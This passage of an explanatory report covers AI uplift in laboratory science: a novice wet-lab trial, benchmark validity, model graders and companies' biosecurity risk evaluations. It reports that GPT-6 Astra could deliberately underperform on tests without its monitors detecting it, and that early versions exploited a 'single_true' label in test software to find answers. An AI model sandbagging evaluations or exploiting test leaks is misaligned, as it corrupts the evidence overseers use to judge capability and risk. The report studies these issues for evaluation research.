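Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished early, 80% of those with models succeeded at it, compared with 63% of the others (P = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues tested four single tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If models had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for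 Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of any benefit is about 86%. For the core tasks together, the same calculation gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because it is also based on results from the other tasks. This is reasonable if language models help to a similar degree with different kinds of work, but the cloning results suggest that they may not.

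Partial progress favoured the models more clearly. The group with models was ahead on 21 of 22 recorded steps, all except the final completion of cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports 16 of 17. The steps in either count are not independent evidence, because only people who have passed the earlier steps of a task can reach the later ones, so a lead at the start carries forward. The lead still suggests that models helped people get started even when they didn't finish.

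### Why nine completions settle so little

Four people with models and five without them completed all three core tasks. If two more people with models had finished, their completion rate would have been 7.8%, and the ratio of their rate to that of the group without models would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18. As Active Site explains, the chances of success on three tasks multiply, so few people finish, and one or two lucky participants can change the result. If the true rate were 6%, the number of completions in a group of 77 would usually fall between 1 and 9.

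The trial was large enough to detect the difference its designers expected, between a 19% success rate without models and 40% with them. Both groups did much worse. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the models had no effect.

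The ratio between the groups remains uncertain, but the result is more informative about how few novices finished. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed specialists and practised forecasters, who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. At 27%, about 21 people with models would have finished, but only four did. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so that forecast was too high.

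The forecasters had some reason for optimism. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and helped run the trial, OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had outscored 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues also chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, the protocol test described earlier. High scores on written questions evidently did not guarantee that the models would help beginners much.

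Studies of computer-based tasks have found different results. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite one in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They warn against comparing this figure directly with the trial's, because the studies measured different kinds of performance.

### Was tacit knowledge the obstacle?

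Chan and colleagues conclude from laboratory studies like this one that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. Some of the trial's evidence supports this conclusion. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them. But participants with models could split their votes among several products, so the comparison understates how helpful they found models overall.

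The results for individual tasks fit the explanation less well. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because it requires careful handling and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group managed it, and models seemed to help most clearly with this task. Cloning requires more planning on a computer, where a language model should be useful, yet the group with models did slightly worse than the internet group.

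In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined that planning more closely. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at one decision in the cloning task, choosing the right items from a supplied list and a suitable way to combine them, which requires no physical handling.

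Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested items for this task, and the original study recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. However, many had requested several items, only some of which were right, so this figure overstates how many people knew which items to use. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong items in their last attempt, and four more used the right items with an unsuitable method.

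| | Original record | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| People who requested items | 60 | 60 |
| People whose choices could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| People who completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |
| Failures that began with the choice | 4 of 48 | 31 of 48 |

The last row changes most. In the original record, nearly all the failures came after planning, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. In the recount, almost two-thirds of the people who failed were using a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. The recount also weakens the result for one of the 22 steps on which the group with models was ahead, requesting the right items.

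Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models, which often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too. People with models requested their first items sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

### How far the recount goes

Tacit knowledge may still have mattered a great deal, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed to complete the task. Some may have lacked manual skill, while others may have run out of time or received bad advice later, and the recount can't separate these causes.

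The 41% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%, because it comes from only 29 people. Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper bound on the success rate, since those who planned badly might have failed at the bench anyway. People who plan well may also be more careful at the bench, in which case a correct plan would have helped the others less.

Counting only the last attempt could exaggerate the role of planning. Suppose someone starts with the right items, fails because of poor technique, concludes that the items were wrong and switches to others. The recount attributes the failure to the choice of items, even though poor technique led to the switch. Classifying every attempt would show how often this happened.

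These counts also cover only people who had models. Wrong advice can explain why the models failed to raise the success rate only if the internet group planned at least as well without that advice as it would have with it. A full explanation requires the same counts for the internet group, 14 of whom completed the cloning task.

The explanation for a trial's result can depend on how the researchers record a single intermediate step. The recount doesn't change the main result, because the same number of people finished, but it does change the likely reason for that result and therefore how much better models should be expected to help. Better advice would help little if the obstacle was a lack of manual skill, but it could help a lot if the obstacle was wrong plans.

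### Newer models and the need for another trial

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The older models also gave much worse answers when a question was badly written, as a beginner's often is. Their test is more relevant than one with questions from experts because it covers what novices really asked.

If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group with models, compared with 18% of the internet group. This rough estimate is optimistic for the reasons above, and it covers only one of the three core tasks.

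Testing new models on participants' old questions still measures the models alone. A better first answer would have changed what the participant asked next, so the rest of the recorded conversation no longer applies. The participant might also have misunderstood or ignored the correct answer. The result is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't measure that uplift.

No randomized trial of novices at the bench with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. A large part of the difficulty is that new models come out before a trial ends. The earlier trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. According to METR, four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmarks suggest, partly because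 companies use this evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Repeating the 2025 trial at the same size would leave the main comparison weak if few people finished again. The trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as in 2025, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 12%. Tasks that about half the participants can complete would give a more precise answer with fewer people, but would reveal less about long sequences of work.

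A new trial could also test the tacit-knowledge explanation directly by adding a third group, given a correct written plan but no model. If that group still mostly failed, the obstacle would be carrying out the plan. If it did much better than the internet group, planning would be a large part of the problem, and comparing the model group with the other two would show how much of that gap a model can close.

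## What a score says about scientific capability

A benchmark score can be accurate and still not support the conclusion people draw from it. In the novice trial, for example, models that scored high on written tests did not clearly help beginners.

Psychologists have long faced this problem with tests of human abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an account of validity that Messick proposed in 1989 and Kane later refined. On this account, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that link a score to its interpretation and use, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another.

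Getting from "the model scores high on laboratory tasks" to "the model can do science" takes four assumptions:

- The tasks are a fair sample of scientific work.
- The grader rewards correct answers.
- The answers were not already available to the model.
- A model that can do the parts can do the whole.

These assumptions often go unstated. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same as general capabilities.

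### Are the tasks a fair sample?

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how a test can mismeasure an ability, either by leaving out part of it or by letting something irrelevant affect the score. Laboratory benchmarks are especially prone to leaving out parts of an ability, because each task needs an answer that someone can mark. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that they limited LABBench2 to abilities that are easy to measure, though they consider these fundamental to research.

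The best way to avoid choosing tasks because they are easy to mark is to draw them from real work. Brueckner and colleagues picked their requests at random from about 18,000 sessions on K-Dense Web. But the sample represents only what people ask of one product, and scientists probably don't send an agent work they think it can't do.

Benchmark makers distort the sample of tasks when they select tasks because models fail them. Suppose a model handles 90 of 100 everyday requests, and the makers keep its 10 failures and 10 of its successes. Its score drops from 90% to 50%, although its ability hasn't changed.

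This kind of selection can also make two equally good models look different. If models A and B each solve 60% of tasks, and their failures are unrelated, then on a benchmark made up only of tasks that A failed, A would score zero and B 60%. Real selection is less drastic, but it still puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. Newer models were not used for filtering, so progress can look faster than it is.

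Easy tasks don't separate models, as benchmark makers point out, so selecting difficult tasks does little harm to a ranking of models that weren't used to select them. But it makes a model's percentage score hard to interpret. A human score on the same tasks would help, and neither K-Bench nor BenchBench-Protocol has one.

Even a human score depends on the test conditions, such as the time allowed. Brueckner and colleagues cite RE-Bench, a 2024 test of research engineering, in which AI agents beat human experts when both had two hours but lost to them when both had eight. A comparison at two hours alone would have wrongly suggested that the agents were also better at longer projects.

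### Does the grader reward correct answers?

Most free-text benchmarks rely on model graders, so researchers check how often these agree with experts. Two graders who both pass most answers will often agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

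In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts and three model graders compared research plans in each of 100 cases. The graders' majority choice matched the experts' 69.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.30, which implies that about 56% agreement was expected by chance. One of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the experts only half the time.

Model graders did better in other comparisons. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two of OpenAI's models agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of about 0.60 and 0.59 respectively. These graders only had to decide whether an answer met a specific criterion, which is easier than choosing the better of two plans, and the tasks were not laboratory work. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a similar result for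 science. Five experts re-marked samples of the model graders' decisions without seeing the original marks, and they agreed with the graders about as well as they agreed with one another.

Average scores are more reliable than single scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests experiment planning, reports the correlation between model graders' scores and two experts' scores for one ability, predictive reasoning. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graders and the experts ranked everything in the same order.

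| What the graders ranked | Model graders with each expert | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by average score | 0.86 and 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Single answers | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.65 |

Averaging largely cancels random disagreements about single answers, but not a shared bias. K-Bench's graders included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models tested. Brueckner and colleagues calculated how much higher it rated itself than the other models, then subtracted the corresponding gap in the other two graders' scores. That left 0.83 points on the ten-point scale, about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5. For Grok 4.5, the other grader that was also tested, the difference was only 0.11 points.

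The graders also disagreed most about scientific accuracy, which a scientist would most want marked reliably. Their accuracy scores differed by an average of 1.47 points, compared with 0.59 for communication. A grader needs to know the subject to judge accuracy, but not to see whether a report is well organised.

A grader can also agree with experts and still be wrong. If experts agree with each other only moderately, matching them is a loose standard. For many plans, the only way to find out which judgment was right is to run the experiment.

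### Was the answer already available?

A model can give a correct answer because it remembers the published one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* tests for this directly by asking each model for a published formula without giving it any data. It counts the formula as memorised if at least three of five answers match.

The rule detects formulas that a model recalls reliably but can miss those it recalls only occasionally. A model that recalls a formula 30% of the time has an 84% chance of producing it no more than twice in five attempts, so the test would usually class the formula as unknown. The data in the real task might then prompt the model to recall it.

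Unpublished results give better protection, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now use them in some tests. But a model can also find clues to the answer in the task itself. In one test, OpenAI gave models five designed proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one did each time, which the models weren't supposed to know. Some versions of GPT-6 Astra from earlier in its training worked this out from a label in the test's software containing "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

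For many purposes, recall does no harm. A scientist who asks for a standard method doesn't care whether the model recalled it or worked it out. Recall matters when someone uses the score to predict how the model will do on an unsolved problem, because the model can't recall an answer that nobody has found.

### Do the parts add up to the whole?

Laurent and colleagues describe real research as being made up of small tasks like those in LABBench2. Even if they are right, high scores on the small tasks don't guarantee success on a whole project, because small error rates add up. Suppose a project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

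The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that everything is right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, none caught | 60% |
| A checker catches and corrects 80% of errors | 90% |
| The same checker, but it shares the misconceptions behind half the errors | 74% |
| No checker, and each of the nine handovers between steps also fails 2% of the time | 50% |
| No checker, but all the errors fall in the same few projects | 95% |

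Checking helps because it cuts the error rate at every step, in this case from 5% to 1%. It helps much less if the checker makes the same mistakes as the model. In the third row, the checker can't detect half the errors, so it catches only 40% of them. A model that reviews its own work is likely to have this problem. A different model may have it too, because Song and colleagues found that leading models often share wrong answers.

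It can also be better for errors to occur together, as in protocol conversion. In the last row, the model completely misunderstands 5% of projects and makes no mistakes in the others, so 95% are correct.

Handovers between steps are easy to overlook because tests of single steps leave them out. A model might correctly design a dilution for a small plate and write a mixing step for a large tube, but the two steps would still not work together.

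There is some evidence that checking matters. In K-Bench, models that checked their own work more generally scored higher. Claude Opus 5 averaged 23.9 checks per run, and the small model Gemma 4 averaged 0.58. But better models may simply check more. For seven of the nine models, runs with more rounds of work scored lower, probably because the model was stuck. Requiring the same model to check more or less often would show how much the checking itself contributes.

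The outcome of a project also depends on who checks the model's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. It also reports that the model did not account for how errors compound over a long programme of work. A project could therefore succeed with an expert and fail with a beginner even if the model were equally accurate at each step.

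Scores on parts of a project can also understate a model's ability, as they did in the search for metal compounds by Song and colleagues, where feedback probably made up for missing knowledge. Testing models on whole projects would settle whether scores on the parts reflect ability on the whole, but there is still little such evidence. Zitnik describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

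### What a low score shows

A single verified success proves that a model can do a task, at least sometimes. A model that fails may still be able to do the task, because the test itself may have caused the failure.

Sometimes a model scores low because it didn't receive what it needed. Laurent and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 Pro's interface didn't accept the required file types, which artificially lowered its scores on tasks that supplied DNA sequences in files. The prompt can also lower a score. On Gamow LabBench, adding one sentence to the prompt turned failures into successes, and Anthropic says that even experts with long experience using language models find it hard to get the most scientific help from them.

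OpenAI's protein test probably shows another kind of misleading failure. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, although naming one of the five proteins at random would have been right 20% of the time. A score so far below chance reflects how the model answered more than its scientific capability. It may have named several proteins or none, since nobody had told it to pick one.

In K-Bench, 248 of the 1,602 runs ended before the model had finished, mostly because it had filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. None of these runs was rated fully successful by a majority of graders. Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash had context windows of the same size, but Muse Spark was cut off in 52.8% of its runs and Gemini in none. Muse Spark often filled its window with repeated, unproductive tool calls, so some of these failures reflect its ability to manage long tasks rather than the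 benchmark's set-up.

A model's score depends on how the grader counts refusals. If a model refuses 20% of the questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly, it scores 48% when refusals count as wrong and 60% when the grader leaves them out. Neither figure measures the model's underlying ability, because the questions it refuses may be harder or easier than average. SecureBio left refused questions out of the scores it reported for GPT-6 Astra. The lower figure may be more relevant to a scientist who needs an answer, because a refusal is as useless to them as an error.

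A model might also do badly on purpose. In experiments that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. This makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, though it isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra underperformed deliberately on laboratory tests.

Finally, the model may be out of date by the time people read its score. SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in early April 2026. By early September, OpenAI had published system cards for two successors, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

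Low scores can still be informative. If several groups give a model suitable tools and clear instructions and it still fails in the same way, the most likely explanation is that it lacks the ability. The evidence that models are weak at choosing experiments is not yet that strong, because much of it comes from small sets of tasks or older models.

### Who makes the tests

Many laboratory benchmarks come from companies with a stake in the results. OpenAI made LifeSciBench and tested its own models on it. Benchmarks also come from Benchling, which sells laboratory software, and K-Dense, which sells a scientific agent. Edison Scientific, which made LABBench2, builds AI systems for science. One of the benchmark's makers has disclosed consulting for Anthropic, whose models the benchmark tests.

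Allueva y Álava (2026), in *Benchmarking*, interviewed Julio Saez-Rodriguez, head of research at the European Bioinformatics Institute, who sees a conflict of interest when the same party develops a method, defines the test and judges the result. The main concern is that several defensible choices, such as which tasks to keep, how to weight a rubric and which metric to report first, can add up to a flattering result even without fraud.

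For K-Bench, K-Dense tested other companies' models without its own product's scientific tools, so it wasn't grading itself. But it still has a commercial interest in the finding that these models often leave work unfinished, because it sells software to help them finish it. K-Dense plans to publish the scores and analysis code but not the users' requests, so outsiders will be able to check the calculations but not repeat the test.

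These companies often have the records and expert staff that realistic tasks require, and they also publish unwelcome results. OpenAI, for example, reported GPT-6 Astra's score of 0.0% along with the flaw in the test. Disclosure lets readers look for bias, but an independent test protects against it better.

In CASP, a biology competition held every two years, researchers predict the structures of proteins that laboratories have only just determined. The organisers then compare the predictions with the real structures, which no competitor has seen. A similar competition could test laboratory judgement using experiments whose results are about to be published.

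An independent referee would still have to choose a metric, and the choice can change the conclusion. Saez-Rodriguez gives the example of models that predict how cells respond when researchers alter their genes. On one common measure, the first large models did no better than simple linear ones, but later studies argue that the large models may do better on others.

### Using scores to plan research

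A laboratory deciding what to hand over to a model needs to know whether the model can do a particular job well enough, given the effort of checking its work, rather than whether it can do science in general.

Conversion is a good candidate. Suppose a scientist takes two hours to write a robot script by hand and 20 minutes to check one written by a model. If one script in ten is wrong and the scientist has to write it by hand, the average time is 20 + 0.1 × 120 = 32 minutes. The laboratory saves time even if the model regularly makes mistakes, as long as the check catches them.

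A model's choice of the next experiment is much harder to check than a protocol it has converted. The scientist may learn whether the model chose well only after weeks of work, and may never learn what the rejected experiment would have shown. GPT-5's near-perfect score for converting ELISA protocols therefore supports letting it convert similar protocols, but not letting it choose which experiment to run.

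The model with the highest average score on a benchmark may also be the wrong choice for a specific job. On 23 requests in K-Bench, only one model got a fully successful rating from most of the graders. That model was Claude Opus 5 on 14 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven, although GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher average. Each model made only one attempt at each request, so some of this is luck, but it still makes sense for a laboratory to try several models on its own past work before choosing.

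### Using scores to judge risk

AI companies also use laboratory evaluations to decide whether a model could help someone cause serious harm with biology or chemistry. They set capability thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model has reached one or might have.

The companies combine several kinds of test. OpenAI's May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists written tests of protocols, troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added tests in which the model predicts unpublished laboratory results. Anthropic uses automated tests and also has specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate its responses (red teaming). In another exercise, biologists worked with experts in using language models to plan how to defend a crop against disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from teams with a specialist in plant disease, though there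 were only five teams.

Setting the thresholds also takes judgement. OpenAI says this is difficult for its new prediction tests, and it based its preliminary thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A score just below one of these thresholds is weak reassurance, because a different panel might have set the threshold lower.

Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging the risk of its most capable models. It says they may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive, and the complications of using models in real laboratories. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched top human performers on one test with unpublished data. It still judged that the model didn't reach its higher threshold, which concerns replacing rare specialists, because of weaknesses such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic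 judgement.

That conclusion relies heavily on the opinions of a few experts, who can disagree sharply. Two chemistry experts compared the model's help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. In June 2026, Anthropic had already described its judgement about Claude Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for earlier models.

A high score on a laboratory benchmark helps a company sell a model to scientists, while a low score on a risk evaluation makes the model easier to release. Judging a model safe to release also depends on inferring inability from poor performance, which is a weaker inference than inferring ability from good performance. Anthropic therefore runs some of its tests on a version without the usual safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. But it suspects that this version has somewhat worse scientific judgement than the one it releases,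 which slightly lowers its confidence in the result.

Companies can respond to such uncertainty by adding safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having high capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic placed wider restrictions on Claude Mythos 5.1 than on weaker models, even though it judged the model to be below the higher threshold. Too much caution deprives legitimate scientists of some useful help, but mistaking a poor test result for inability could do far more harm. The companies can therefore reasonably act on much weaker evidence than a laboratory would need before trusting a model to choose its experiments.
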